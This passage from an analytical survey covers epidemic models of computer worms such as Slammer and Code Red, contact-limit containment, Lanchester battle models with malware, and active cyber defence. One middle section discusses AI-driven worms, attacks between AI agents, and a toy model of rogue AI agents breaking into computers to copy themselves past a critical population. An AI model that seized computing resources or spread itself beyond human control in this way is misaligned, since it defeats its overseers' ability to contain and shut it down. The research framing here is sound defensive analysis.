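Human countermeasures to Slammer came too late to affect the number of infections. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, which Moore and colleagues considered quick, but nearly every vulnerable machine was infected before the first filters were in place. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, which protected the defenders who had installed it. For everyone else, γ was effectively zero while the worm was spreading. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

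They also pointed out that speed makes rare software worth attacking. A worm fast enough to infect 75,000 machines in ten minutes could infect a population of 20,000 vulnerable machines in under an hour, even though each contact is less likely to find one.

### Why chance decides the first few infections

An equation like dI/dt = (β − γ)I describes the average number of infected machines. The actual number will be close to the average when thousands of machines are infected, but it can be very different when only one is, because somebody may clean that machine before it infects anything.

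At the rates used above, the next thing to happen to an infected machine is a cleaning with probability 0.1/0.6, or one in six, and a new infection with probability five in six. Let q be the probability that an outbreak starting from one machine dies out by chance. Either someone cleans the machine straight away, or there are two infected machines and both of their lines of infection have to die out:

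q = 1/6 + (5/6)q²

The solution is q = 1/5, so one outbreak in five fails even though the reproduction number is 5. With ten infected machines at the start, all ten lines must die out for the outbreak to fail, which has a probability of about one in ten million. This is probably why chance hardly mattered when Zou and colleagues ran their Code Red simulation 100 times, starting each run with ten infected machines. The highest and lowest curves never differed by more than 0.227% of the population.

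Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, based a defence on the early phase of a worm's spread. They used a branching process, which counts infections by generation instead of by the hour. The first infected machines are generation zero, and the machines they infect are generation one. If each infected machine can contact at most M addresses, and a fraction p of all addresses belong to vulnerable machines, then each infected machine infects Mp others on average. The worm is certain to die out if Mp is at most 1.

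Code Red had about 360,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion possible addresses, so only one contact in 11,930 found a target. A limit of 11,930 contacts per machine would have been enough to stop it eventually. For Slammer, with 120,000 vulnerable machines, the limit would have been 35,791. A lower limit also keeps the outbreak small, as these results for Code Red show, starting from ten infected machines:

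| Contact limit | Infections caused by each machine, on average | Final size, on average | Final size in 95% of outbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.42 | 17 | 27 or fewer |
| 7,500 | 0.63 | 27 | 50 or fewer |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 62 | 150 or fewer |

The final size of an outbreak varies a lot when the average is close to 1. Two of the paper's simulated outbreaks with a limit of 10,000 infected 55 and about 300 machines.

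The limit applies to the total number of different addresses a machine contacts over weeks or a month, not to its speed, so a slow worm also reaches it eventually. A machine that reaches the limit must be thoroughly checked before it can rejoin the network. Sellke and colleagues tested the idea on 30 days of records from 1,645 computers at a research laboratory. Of these, 97% contacted fewer than 100 addresses, and the busiest contacted about 4,000, so none would have reached a limit of 5,000.

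Computers today may well contact more addresses than that. The defence also works best if everyone adopts it, and something outside each machine should count its contacts, since an intruder in control of the machine could tamper with its counter. Most importantly, the limit depends on p. If a worm could locate vulnerable machines well enough that one contact in 100 succeeded, the limit would have to be 100. Sellke and colleagues left worms that choose their targets to later work.

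### Uneven networks and unequal machines

All the models described so far assume uniform mixing. Zou and colleagues argue that this assumption was wrong for the viruses of the early 1990s, which people passed along on disks, but reasonable for a worm like Code Red that could contact any address directly. Slammer's spread closely fit the SI model in its first minutes, which supports their argument. For malware that spreads through email contacts or within company networks, the pattern of connections matters much more.

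Network models replace S/N with a map of which machines can reach which others. On a ring, where each machine has two neighbours, an infection is sure to die out quickly if the infection rate along each link is less than half the cleaning rate. If 100 machines are each connected only to a central server instead, the average number of links per machine is still about two. But the infection rate must then be less than a tenth of the cleaning rate to give the same guarantee, because the server can catch the infection from any of the 100 machines and pass it back to all of them.

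Many real networks have a few hubs with a very large number of connections. The physicists Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani concluded that a virus can spread widely in such a network even at very low levels of infection. The biologist Alun Lloyd objected, eWeek reported, that their model allowed machines to catch the virus again and continue spreading it. Their conclusion therefore depends partly on whether SIS describes the machines better than SIR. Defenders can restore the epidemic threshold by protecting the hubs, but protecting the same number of random machines does little.

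Machines also differ in how fast they infect others and how soon someone cleans them. During Slammer, the fastest machine that Moore and colleagues observed made 26,000 contacts a second, against an average of about 4,000. Modellers usually divide the population into groups with their own rates, and the result can differ greatly from one calculated with average rates. Suppose β is 0.5 and all machines are equally easy to infect, but owners clean half of them at a rate of 0.2 an hour and the other half at 0.02. The average cleaning rate is 0.11, which would give a reproduction number of 4.5. But infections last five hours in one half and 50 in the other, or 27.5 hours on average, so the true figure is 13.75. Machines that are cleaned slowly keep an infection going, and they are probably one reason the Conficker worm took years to decline.

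### Malware that adapts

The assumptions that the worm exploits a single, unchanging flaw and that nobody directs it are harder to correct. Even an old-fashioned worm like Code Red stopped at midnight and restarted on 1 August on its author's schedule, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that only someone who had read its code could have predicted this. Moore and colleagues warn that a more sophisticated worm than Slammer might have gone quiet after ten minutes, leaving many infected machines that nobody would ever identify.

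*Understanding Malware Propagation Dynamics through Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) uses records of real outbreaks to compare classical equations with models that replace some or all of those equations with a neural network. It finds that network limits and changing security responses held back real malware in ways that the classical models miss. But most worms in past outbreaks didn't adapt, so a model trained on those outbreaks may not help much with worms that do.

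AI makes it less safe to assume that a worm always exploits the same flaw. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses an AI model to work out a separate attack for each machine it encounters. The worm runs the model on computers it has already taken over, so the attacker pays nothing extra for new infections.

In an epidemic model, a worm that can use several flaws makes S larger and patching less effective. Suppose the reproduction number is 5 and owners have patched one flaw on 80% of machines, which is just enough to stop a worm that uses only that flaw. If a worm can use any of five flaws, each patched on a random 80% of machines, about 67% of machines are missing at least one patch, and each infected machine infects about 3.4 others. In practice, the same careful owners probably install all five patches, which would lower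 both figures.

An epidemic model of AI-driven malware also needs to include how often an attack succeeds. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a worm that spreads between AI agents. In 2,250 trials on an isolated test network, 63% of attacks succeeded, and in further tests the infection passed along chains of up to five steps. The reproduction number also depends on how many other agents an infected one attacks before somebody cleans it. At a 63% success rate, attacking five agents would infect about three on average, which is enough for an outbreak, but the infection would die out if each infected agent attacked only one other.

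Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of rogue AI agents that break into computers in order to run more agents. N is now the number of active agents, not of machines:

τ dN/dt = N(κp − μ)

In each interval of length τ, the agents try to gain more computing power and succeed with probability p. Success adds κ new agents for each existing one. Detection, shutdown or lack of resources removes a fraction μ of the agents in each interval. If every agent works alone, p is fixed and the model has an ordinary epidemic threshold, so a population of any size grows if κp is greater than μ.

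If the agents work together, p rises with N. Crawley and Tanaka treat each attempt as a search through possible steps, in which each doubling of the work removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. Suppose κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, so the agents need to succeed 20% of the time to replace their losses. If 100 agents succeed 10% of the time, and each doubling of their number removes a tenth of the remaining failures, the population breaks even at about 217 agents. A group of 200 slowly shrinks, while a group of 400 grows by about 3.5% in the next interval and faster after that.

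In the standard models a single infected machine can start an outbreak, but here a small group fails where a larger group of identical agents succeeds. Defenders could therefore win without finding every agent, by keeping the population below the critical size. For the same reason, a safety test with a few agents can't rule out growth in a larger population.

The model leaves out two things that would slow the agents. It assumes that the supply of computers never runs out, so it covers only the early phase of growth, and that larger groups are no easier to detect than small ones. Crawley and Tanaka call it a toy theory and do not offer it as a forecast. The critical size depends on how much better agents perform when more of them work together, which researchers have only begun to measure.

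## Models that combine battle and malware

Since about 2012, military analysts have combined Lanchester's equations with models of malware to study ordinary battles between forces whose tanks, ships or aircraft depend on computers. Guns and missiles destroy units, as in Lanchester's equations. Malware only makes a unit fight less effectively, for example by cutting off its communications, until someone removes the infection.

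Under the square law, losing effectiveness does less harm than losing units. A force that loses half its units has a quarter of its strength left, while a force whose units all become half as effective keeps half its strength and can recover the rest.

### A sudden loss of effectiveness

Harrison Schramm, a US Navy officer, published the simplest version in *Lanchester Models with Discontinuities* (2012). One side's effectiveness drops at a single moment, which he calls a shock, and stays low for the rest of the battle. Yildiz (2014), in *Modeling the Effects of Cyber Operations on Kinetic Battles*, a master's thesis, works through an example with 1,000 units on each side. He doesn't specify the unit of time, so an hour will do. Each Blue unit destroys 0.5 Red units an hour, and each Red unit destroys 0.3 Blue ones. Let Z be the number of Red units, since R is needed later for patched ones.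 Without malware, the difference in strength is

0.5 × 1,000² − 0.3 × 1,000² = 200,000

and Blue wins with about 632 units left.

Red's malware then cuts Blue's effectiveness to 0.05, and in Yildiz's run Red wins. Yildiz doesn't calculate how late the shock would have to come for Blue to win anyway, but this follows from the square law. After the shock, Blue wins only if 0.05B² is greater than 0.3Z², so B² must be more than six times Z². Before the shock, B² is always 400,000 + 0.6Z². Blue therefore wins only if Red is already below about 272 units when the shock comes. The battle reaches that point after 1.8 hours, when Blue has about 667 units, and without malware it would have ended after 2.7 hours. The attack therefore changes the winner if it comes at any time in roughly the first two thirds of the battle. If it comes at the very start, Red wins with about 913 units left.

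Yildiz adds a second shock that restores Blue's effectiveness. Let b be Blue's normal effectiveness and b′ its reduced one, and suppose Blue has B₁ units when the malware strikes and B₂ when it recovers. The difference in strength then shifts in Red's favour by

(b − b′)(B₁² − B₂²)

In the example, Blue can lose up to 200,000 and still win. If the malware strikes after one hour, Blue has 768 units and must recover before it falls to 382, about two and a half hours later. In one of Yildiz's own runs, Blue recovers in time to win, but Red wins if the degraded period is 30% longer.

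He also recommends faster recovery because, he says, halving the degraded period cuts the damage to a quarter. His formula shows a smaller but still large benefit, because the damage grows roughly in proportion to the length of the period, not to its square. In the example, halving the period from about 2.5 hours to 1.2 reduces the loss from 200,000 to about 120,000.

His advice to spread a force over several separate networks is easier to defend. Suppose Blue's 1,000 units use three networks, the malware disables only one network at the start of the battle, and Red's fire falls evenly on all units. Blue's average effectiveness is 0.35, compared with 0.05 on a single network, and Blue wins with about 378 units left. With two networks, Blue's average effectiveness would be 0.275, and Red would narrowly win.

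In reality nobody knows in advance when such a change will come. Schramm and Dimitrov (2012), in *Differential Equation Models for Sharp Threshold Dynamics*, treat its timing as random. In their malware model, defenders monitor m of the N machines as "sentinels", and an infection spreads unnoticed until one of these detects it. All owners then receive a patch, which each installs with a fixed probability per round. If I machines are infected and an infected sentinel fails to notice the malware in a given round with probability α, the chance of detection in that round is

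1 − α^(Im/N)

Defenders are more likely to detect an infection as it grows. With ten sentinels among 1,000 machines and α equal to 0.5, the chance of detection per round is about 7% when ten machines are infected and 50% when 100 are. At any given time, a single outbreak has either been detected or not, so Schramm and Dimitrov calculate an average over detected and undetected outbreaks.

### Recovery or reinforcements

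Suppose Blue is fighting at reduced effectiveness and can get one kind of help. It can have its computers repaired, or it can have Bᵣ extra units that will also fight at the reduced effectiveness. Yildiz gives a rule for fights to the finish: choose repair if

(b − b′)/b′ > (Bᵣ/B)²

where B is the number of Blue units left. For reinforcements of 10%, the right-hand side is 0.01. Repair would then be the better choice whenever normal effectiveness is more than 1% above the reduced level.

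This threshold is much too low. Yildiz calculates the reinforcements' strength as b′Bᵣ², as if they fought a battle of their own. But they join the existing force, and under the square law the combined strength is b′(B + Bᵣ)². Repair gives bB². So repair is better only if

b/b′ > (1 + Bᵣ/B)²

With 10% reinforcements, the right-hand side is 1.21, so normal effectiveness has to be at least 21% above the reduced level, not 1%. Suppose malware has lowered Blue's effectiveness from 0.5 to 0.45, so the normal level is 11% above the reduced one. Yildiz's rule would favour repair, even though repair multiplies Blue's strength by 1.11 and the extra units would multiply it by 1.21.

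The correction matters most for mild malware. After a drop from 0.5 to 0.05, repair makes Blue ten times as strong. Reinforcements would have to be more than twice as large as the remaining force to have the same effect. Both rules assume that repairs are instant and certain to work. If repairs take time, reinforcements become more attractive.

### Malware that spreads during the battle

A shock affects the whole force, or a fixed part of it, at once. Schramm and Gaver (2013), in *Lanchester for Cyber*, instead let the malware spread from unit to unit while the battle goes on. Only Blue can be infected in their basic model. Its B units are divided into S susceptible, I infected and R patched ones, as in the SIR model. With Red's effectiveness written as r, the four equations that Yildiz reproduces are:

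dZ/dt = −b(S + R) − b′I

dS/dt = −ξSI − ηSR − rZ × S/B

dI/dt = ξSI − ηIR − rZ × I/B

dR/dt = ηSR + ηIR − rZ × R/B

The first line gives Red's losses. Blue's susceptible and patched units fire with normal effectiveness b, and its infected units with reduced effectiveness b′. In the other lines, ξSI is the rate at which infected units infect susceptible ones. The last term in each is Red's fire, rZ, divided among the three groups in proportion to their size. Infection doesn't make a unit easier to destroy, so if 30% of Blue's units are infected, they take 30% of Blue's losses.

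The patching terms, ηSR and ηIR, represent a patch that spreads by contact, like a second infection. A patched unit can pass the patch to any susceptible or infected unit it meets, so the more patched units there are, the faster the patch spreads. In the ordinary SIR model, by contrast, infected machines recover at a fixed rate. If no unit is patched at the start, R stays at zero and no infected unit recovers.

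The infection grows as long as ξS is greater than ηR, so the outcome depends on how fast the malware spreads compared with the patch. Suppose 1,000 units are not fighting, of which one is infected and 50 are patched at the start. If the patch spreads as fast as the malware, the infection peaks at about five units. If the malware spreads ten times as fast, the infection peaks at about 837.

Schramm and Gaver derived a rule for deciding whether a model has to include the malware's spread explicitly, based on comparing the speed of the malware with the speed of the battle. If the malware is much faster than both the battle and the patch, it infects almost every unit before many have been lost, and a shock describes it well enough. If it is much slower than the battle, the fighting ends before the malware matters. Modelers need the full equations only when the malware's speed falls between these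 two cases.

As Yildiz prints the rule, the malware counts as fast if

S₀²ξ(b − b′) ≫ 4bZ₀²r

where S₀ and Z₀ are starting numbers. This can't be quite right, because the two sides have different units, and counting the forces in companies instead of soldiers would change the answer. It also fails for Yildiz's own standard example, in which b is 0.1, b′ is 0.01, r is 0.1 and ξ is 0.005, with 949 susceptible Blue units and 1,000 Red ones. The left side is about 405 and the right side 40,000, so the malware should be too slow to matter, yet in his simulations it decides the battle. The square on Z₀ may be a misprint. Without it the units match, and the left side is about ten times the right.

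Schramm and Gaver also extend their model to a force divided by location and by network, using a front and a rear echelon as their example. This relaxes the assumption that every unit can infect every other. That assumption is doubtful for an army whose front-line vehicles and supply depots use different systems.

### When both sides are infected

Yildiz lets both sides use malware. Each side now has susceptible, infected and patched units, which makes six equations of the same form as before. With subscripts for the two sides, the total losses are:

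dB/dt = −r(S_Z + R_Z) − r′I_Z

dZ/dt = −b(S_B + R_B) − b′I_B

A force's average effectiveness falls in proportion to the infected share. If 84% of Blue's units are infected and infection cuts each unit's effectiveness from 0.1 to 0.01, Blue's average is about 0.024.

In his standard battle, each side has 1,000 units, of which 50 are patched, and all the rates are the same. If neither side is infected, the battle is a draw. If one Red unit and no Blue units start infected, Blue wins clearly. Starting with 50 or even 500 infected Red units makes little further difference, because the malware quickly infects most of the force anyway.

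If each side starts with one infected unit, the battle is a draw again. Yildiz then makes Red larger and looks for changes on Red's side that would cancel the advantage:

| Red units | Patched at the start | Red's patching rate | Infection rate within Red | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | Draw |
| 1,051 | 50 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | Red wins, about 40% left |
| 1,131 | 50 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | Red wins, about 60% left |
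| 1,131 | 50 | 0.0003 | 0.005 | Red wins, fewer left |
| 1,131 | 50 | 0.00028 | 0.005 | Draw |
| 1,131 | 50 | 0.0002 | 0.005 | Blue wins |
| 1,131 | 14 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | Draw |
| 1,131 | 50 | 0.0005 | 0.8 | Red wins narrowly |

A 13% numerical advantage has about the same effect as an 80% higher patching rate, or 36 more patched units at the start. Making the malware spread 160 times as fast through Red does not reverse the result.

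Yildiz concludes that defence may be more effective than attack in cyber operations, but this depends heavily on his starting values. At the standard rates and without any fighting, the malware would infect half of the unpatched units in about an hour and a half, while the patch would need almost six hours to reach half of the force. Speeding up the malware can therefore save an hour or so at most, while speeding up the patch can save several. If the malware were slow and the patch fast, the malware's speed would matter much more.

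Red's larger size helps it in both combat and patching. By the square law alone, 1,131 units fighting 1,000 equally effective ones would end with about 528, somewhat fewer than in Yildiz's run. Faster patching probably explains much of the difference. The terms ηSR and ηIR multiply two numbers of units without dividing by the size of the force, so each patched unit reaches more of the others in a larger force. Without losses, half of Red's units would be patched after 5.4 hours and half of Blue's after 5.9. It is an open question whether a larger army really repairs its computers faster, since it may have more technicians but also has more computers to maintain.

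The patching rate can also decide a battle between equally large forces. In another pair of runs, infection cuts Blue's effectiveness from 0.1 to 0.01 but leaves Red's at 0.045. Blue loses with a patching rate of 0.0002 and wins with a rate of 0.0003.

Yildiz proposes several extensions but gives no numerical results for them. In one, Blue can restrict its own communications to slow the infection, which multiplies the rates of infection, patching and Blue's fire by a factor T between 0 and 1. If T is constant and Red isn't infected, the restriction can't help, because it slows all three equally while Red continues to fire at full speed. Setting T to one half has the same effect on the result as making Red's units twice as effective. The restriction would be useful only if it slowed the malware more than it slowed the patch and Blue's fire, for example if technicians could install the patch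 by hand.

### Thousands of random battles

A handful of chosen examples can't show how often malware changes the winner. Draeger and Öttl (2018), in *Malware Epidemic Effects in a Lanchester Conflict Model*, tried to find out by simulating thousands of battles with random parameters. Their model resembles Yildiz's but has more adjustable parts. These are the equations for Blue, with the subscript r for Red's values:

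F = δᵣ(Sᵣᵖ + Rᵣᵖ + ηᵣIᵣᵖ)

dS/dt = −βSI/N − γS − F × S^q − αᵣ(Sᵣ + Rᵣ)S

dI/dt = βSI/N − γ̃I(S + R)/N − F × I^q + αᵣ(Sᵣ + Rᵣ)S

dR/dt = γS + γ̃I(S + R)/N − F × R^q

F is Red's fire. δᵣ is the effectiveness of a healthy Red unit, and ηᵣ (unrelated to patching here) is the fraction of that effectiveness an infected unit retains. The exponents p and q determine the law of combat. An undivided force follows the square law when p = 1 and q = 0, and the linear law when both equal 1.

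In the malware terms, N is the number of surviving Blue units. Blue's infected units infect others at rate β, and Red's healthy units keep attacking from outside at rate αᵣ. Owners patch susceptible units at a steady rate γ, so the patch no longer has to spread from units that already have it. An infected unit can recover only with help from a healthy one, at rate γ̃. Because the contact terms are divided by N, a larger force doesn't patch itself faster. This removes the extra advantage that size gave Red in Yildiz's runs.

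The malware attack, the battle and the patching can each start at a different time. Draeger and Öttl drew every parameter uniformly at random from a range. Forces varied between 0.1 and 1, p and q between 0 and 3, and the malware attack could start up to two time units before the battle or up to four after it began. They ran 7,150 simulations for each of several situations, such as when only one side uses malware.

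Malware reversed the result in what the paper describes as a significant fraction of battles, shown only in a bar chart with no percentage in the text. The fraction was especially large when malware affected only one side, and usually a little higher in long battles, where malware had more time to spread.

In the battles that Blue would have lost without malware, Red finished on average 0.381 ahead in surviving units, on a scale where the largest possible force is 1. When only Blue benefited from malware, Red's lead shrank by about a quarter, to 0.277. When both sides used it, the lead shrank by only 9%, to 0.348. Malware therefore helped the weaker side, but on average most of Red's lead remained. These averages depend on the ranges chosen, which Draeger and Öttl describe as subjective.

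They found that malware helps its user most if the infection peaks during the battle. Very aggressive malware can peak too early, so that the enemy has patched many units by the time the fighting starts. Reacting as early as possible can also hurt the defender, because early patching may slow the infection without stopping it and move the peak from the days before the battle into the battle.

These results show that such outcomes are possible, but not how often they occur. A defender could exploit the timing only if it knew when the battle would begin, and would otherwise have little reason to delay patching. In the simulations, being the only side able to patch moved the average result by about 0.05 in that side's favour, while being the only side to benefit from malware moved it by about 0.08 on the same scale. Yildiz ranked the two in the opposite order, probably because Draeger and Öttl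 drew their infection and patching rates from wide ranges, while Yildiz started with malware that was already very fast.

### How a divided force takes fire

The equations have a flaw that affects all these figures. Under the square law q is 0, so S^q, I^q and R^q all equal 1 as long as each group has some units, and each group takes the whole of Red's fire. A Blue force with 900 susceptible, 50 infected and 50 patched units would therefore lose three times as many units an hour as one with 1,000 susceptible units, even if the infection itself did no harm.

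Draeger and Öttl noticed that a group's size could fall below zero when q is small, so they added a correction that reduces the fire on a group to zero as the group empties. But the correction has little effect until the group is almost gone. A group with 0.001 units, on a scale where the largest force is 1, still takes about 90% of the full fire.

The distortion reverses when q is greater than 1. If a force is divided into three equal groups, its losses are multiplied by 3^(1−q), which is 3 for q = 0, about 1.7 for q = 0.5, and one third for q = 2. Only q = 1 leaves the losses unchanged, as it should. The exponent p distorts a force's own firepower in the same way. Since Draeger and Öttl drew both exponents from between 0 and 3, few of their battles can have had both close to 1.

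The paper's comparison of battles with and without malware is partly protected from the distortion caused by dividing Red's fire incorrectly, because the distortion is present in both. For the battle "without" malware, the paper sets η to 1, so that infected units fight normally, and leaves everything else unchanged, including the division of the force into groups. The paper describes this as a pure Lanchester battle, but it is one only if p and q are both 1. The fraction of battles in which malware changes the winner might be higher or lower if Red's fire were divided correctly.

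Schramm and Gaver avoid the problem by using the fractions S/B, I/B and R/B, which always add up to 1, and Yildiz keeps these fractions. A model with a general exponent could also avoid the problem by calculating the whole force's losses first and then dividing them among the groups.

### Malware that disrupts coordination

In the models described so far, infected units only fight less well. Nguyen's *A Simultaneous Cyber-attack and a Missile Attack* models units that can no longer work together. It doesn't use Lanchester's equations. Three missiles approach defenders who have six interceptors, while malware spreads through the defenders' command systems according to an SIR model. In Nguyen's example, the defenders take about twenty minutes to remove the infection, and a missile attack lasts less than an hour.

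Normally the defenders fire one interceptor at each missile, check the results, and fire again at any missile they missed. If each interceptor hits with a probability of 70%, they stop all three missiles about 75% of the time and use four interceptors on average. If the malware takes away the first of their two chances to fire, they have to launch two interceptors at each missile at once, which works just as often but always uses all six.

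Losing coordination is far worse. Nguyen assumes that malware stops the defenders from spreading their interceptors evenly, and that every possible division of six interceptors among three missiles is equally likely. The chance of stopping all three then falls to about 27%, even though each interceptor works as well as before. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because it treats firing all six at one particular missile as being as likely as firing two at each. If each interceptor were aimed at a random missile instead, the chance would still fall to about 46%.

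A model in which each infected unit loses a fixed part of its effectiveness would miss this kind of damage. Yildiz makes a similar point about forces that depend on one central server. If malware reaches the server, the number of other infected units may hardly matter, and the damage is better described as a sudden shock than as a gradual epidemic.

### Untested assumptions

Draeger and Öttl wrote in 2018 that no data from real combined battles were available for comparison, and Yildiz names validation against real data as one of the main tasks for later research. Draeger and Öttl checked that their equations behave like an ordinary Lanchester model without malware and like an epidemic model without fighting. This can catch mistakes, but it can't show that malware and fighting affect each other in the way Draeger and Öttl assume.

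The models link battle and malware through the share of effectiveness that an infected unit keeps, which nobody has measured in battle. Yildiz usually sets it to 10%, while Draeger and Öttl allow anything from 0 to 100%. In the shock example, if the malware struck at the very start, Blue would still win as long as its units kept more than 60% of their effectiveness. Draeger and Öttl's assumption that infection doesn't make a unit easier to destroy is also uncertain. They consider it reasonable for tanks but less so for ships and aircraft, which use computers to defend themselves.

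In the versions that Schramm and Gaver, Yildiz, and Draeger and Öttl simulated or solved, each force also faces only one kind of malware, and a patched unit is permanently immune. A force that survives long enough will therefore regain its effectiveness. In Yildiz's runs with the patching rate of 0.0003, if there were no fighting, Blue would need about ten hours to patch half of its units. If Red could introduce new malware every ten hours that earlier patches did not stop, most of Blue's force would be infected most of the time, and the patching rate with which Blue won the battle might no longer be enough.

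Finally, an infected unit in these battle models keeps fighting for its own side, even if it fights badly. If malware disables a tank's radio, the crew still fires at the enemy, but an attacker can use a compromised computer against its owner.

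## When machines change sides

When an attacker takes over a computer, the computer stops working for its owner and starts working for the attacker. This conversion shifts the balance faster than attrition, which only destroys machines. Suppose Red has 500 machines and Blue has 1,000. If Red destroys 100 of Blue's machines, it has 500 against Blue's 900. If it captures them instead, it has 600 against 900. Capture leaves the total at 1,500, so the winner can finish with more machines than it had at the start.

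Epidemic models already include conversion, but only infected machines convert others. Since 2013 the computer scientists Shouhuai Xu and Wenlian Lu have published models in which defended machines also convert others, by finding compromised machines and returning them to their owners' control. They call this active cyber defence. Its usual form is a "white worm", a program that spreads like a malicious worm but removes infections.

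### Random contacts

Lu, Xu and Yi (2016), in *Optimizing Active Cyber Defense*, present the simplest version. Let i be the defended share of all machines, so that 1 − i is the compromised share. Machines meet at random. The defenders' power α_B is the rate at which a defended machine would win back others if all the others were compromised, and α_R is the same for the attacker. Then

di/dt = α_B i(1 − i) − α_R (1 − i)i = (α_B − α_R) i(1 − i)

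Both terms contain the same product because every capture, in either direction, needs one machine of each kind. A larger defended share means more machines searching for intruders but also more targets for the intruders, and the two effects cancel exactly. The side with the higher power therefore wins from any starting share above zero. If the two powers are equal, the shares don't change.

A majority still buys time. If the attacker has the higher power, its share grows from p to q in a time of

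T = ln[ q/(1 − q) × (1 − p)/p ] / (α_R − α_B)

The time the attacker needs to go from 10% of the machines to 90% is ln 81, or 4.39, divided by the difference in power. If α_R is 0.5 per hour and α_B is 0.4, that is about 44 hours. If the attacker starts with 1% instead, it needs about 68 hours, so defenders who start with 99% of the machines instead of 90% gain a day. If they start with 90%, raising α_B from 0.4 to 0.45 would gain them almost two days, and raising it above 0.5 would win them the conflict.

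As in an epidemic, chance matters when the attacker has only a few machines. At these rates, the defenders have a 0.4/0.9 chance, or about 44%, of cleaning a lone intruder before it captures anything, and a 0.4/0.5 chance, or 80%, that its line of infections eventually dies out. The chance that every line dies out falls to about 11% with ten intruders and is negligible with 100. A very large majority can therefore win by luck against a slightly stronger attacker, as long as the attacker's machines number in the single digits or low tens.

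Lu and colleagues also let the defender choose its power between two limits, with a penalty for using more. The starting share then matters again, because extra power changes the share i by an amount proportional to i(1 − i), which is small when either side holds nearly everything. In their numerical example, full power is worth the penalty only while the defended share is between about 15% and 85%. Below that range, the defender should stop relying on active defence alone, and above it, the defender should use less power and accept some compromised machines.

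When the model penalizes the attacker as well as the defender, part of the attacker's penalty comes from exposing valuable tools such as zero-days. If that penalty is high enough, the attacker's best strategy is never to use them. Lu and colleagues write that the defender then always takes the whole network, but in their own solution the defender eases off when its share of the network reaches the upper limit. The two sides' powers are then equal, and the share stops there.

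### Lanchester's aimed fire with capture

An attacker that already knows where its targets are doesn't have to contact machines at random, so each of its machines might capture others at a steady rate however few are left. This resembles Lanchester's aimed fire, except that captured machines join the other side. The following derivation is original, not a published model, and nobody has tested it against data. With B Blue machines, R Red ones, and b and r as the number of enemies that each machine captures in an hour:

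dB/dt = bB − rR

dR/dt = rR − bB

Blue wins if bB is greater than rR at the start. Blue then gains machines from Red, which raises bB and lowers rR, so its lead widens until it has every machine. The condition uses each side's number of machines, not its square.

Capture removes the square because it changes the condition for two sides to be evenly matched. In a battle of attrition, they are evenly matched if they lose the same percentage of their units each hour. A small side therefore has to lose fewer units than a large one, so it needs far better units. With capture, the sides are evenly matched if each captures the same number of machines an hour.

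Suppose Blue has 1,000 machines, Red has 500, and each machine captures 0.01 enemy machines an hour. In the first hour, Blue captures about 10 machines and loses about 5. After about 55 hours, Blue has all 1,500. If machines were destroyed instead of captured, as in Lanchester's square law, the battle would take just as long but leave Blue with about 866. If Red's machines are twice as effective, each side captures 10 machines an hour and neither gains, whereas under the square law Blue would still win with about 707 left.

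The model of Lu and colleagues has the same relationship to Lanchester's area fire, in which losses also depend on the product of the two numbers. So capture removes one power of numbers in each case. The table gives the number of times as effective an outnumbered side's machines must be to match a nine-to-one majority:

| | Attrition | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Every machine always has a target at hand | 81 | 9 |
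| Targets become harder to find as they become fewer | 9 | 1 |

The capturing version of aimed fire makes several strong assumptions: every machine can reach an enemy at any time, a captured machine immediately fights for its new side as effectively as that side's other machines, and nobody can make a machine permanently immune. Against machines nine times as effective as its own, Blue would need a majority of nine to one if every captured machine could be used, about 5.6 to one if captors wrecked half of the machines they took, and three to one if every loss were permanent.

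The least realistic assumption is probably that defenders can aim. Intruders usually hide, as Deitchman's guerrillas do, while the defended machines are in plain sight. Suppose that Red's machines aim but Blue's have to check machines at random. Let b now be the number of machines that a Blue one would win back in an hour if every machine it checked were compromised, and N the total. Then

dR/dt = rR − bB × R/N = (r − bB/N)R

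Blue wins if b times its share of the machines is greater than r. With half of the machines, it needs to be more than twice as effective as Red. With nine tenths, it needs to be at least 11% more effective. A bigger majority brings this margin closer to zero, but Blue can't win if its machines are less effective than Red's.

### Machines and their neighbours

In a real network, each machine can reach only some of the others. Xu, Lu and Li (2013), in *A Stochastic Model of Active Cyber Defense Dynamics*, describe a network in which a machine's fate depends on its neighbours, the machines directly linked to it. Let x be the fraction of a machine's neighbours that are defended. If the machine is compromised, the defenders win it back at a rate f(x). If it is defended, it falls to the attacker at a rate 1 − f(x). The probability P that the machine is defended then changes as

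dP/dt = f(x)(1 − P) − (1 − f(x))P = f(x) − P

Xu and colleagues call f a combat-power function. It is 0 when no neighbour is defended and 1 when all are. If f(x) equals x, neither side has an advantage. They study four other shapes and simulate each one on networks of 2,000 machines, averaging 50 runs:

| Type | Shape of f(x) | Simulated example | Defended at the start | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
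| I | Jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold | Threshold of 1/3 | 40% | Defender |
| | | | 20% | Attacker |
| II | S-shaped, below x before a threshold and above x after it | Threshold of 1/2 | 60% | Defender |
| | | | 40% | Attacker |
| III | Above x everywhere in between | √x | 2% | Defender |
| IV | Below x everywhere in between | x² | 98% | Attacker |

In Types I and II, the defender takes the whole network if more than the threshold share of every machine's neighbours are defended at the start. The attacker takes it if the defended share is below the threshold everywhere. Defenders who start below the threshold can first clean some machines by hand, then let the white worm clean the rest. Types III and IV have no threshold, and the side with the better combat-power function wins from almost any start, as in the model of Lu and colleagues. In the Type IV simulations, even a 98% majority did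 not prevent defeat.

Whether a majority wins therefore depends on the shape of a curve that nobody has measured. Xu and colleagues suggest finding it through experiments or by analysing attack and defence tools, but leave this to others. A threshold is hard to reconcile with how ordinary worms spread. In a Type I model with a threshold of one half, a machine is perfectly safe as long as most of its neighbours are defended, so a single intruder could never spread in a well-connected network. But Code Red and Slammer spread to tens or hundreds of thousands of machines while nearly all the others were still uninfected. Thresholds are more plausible where attackers succeed only by working together, like the cooperating AI agents in Crawley and Tanaka's model.

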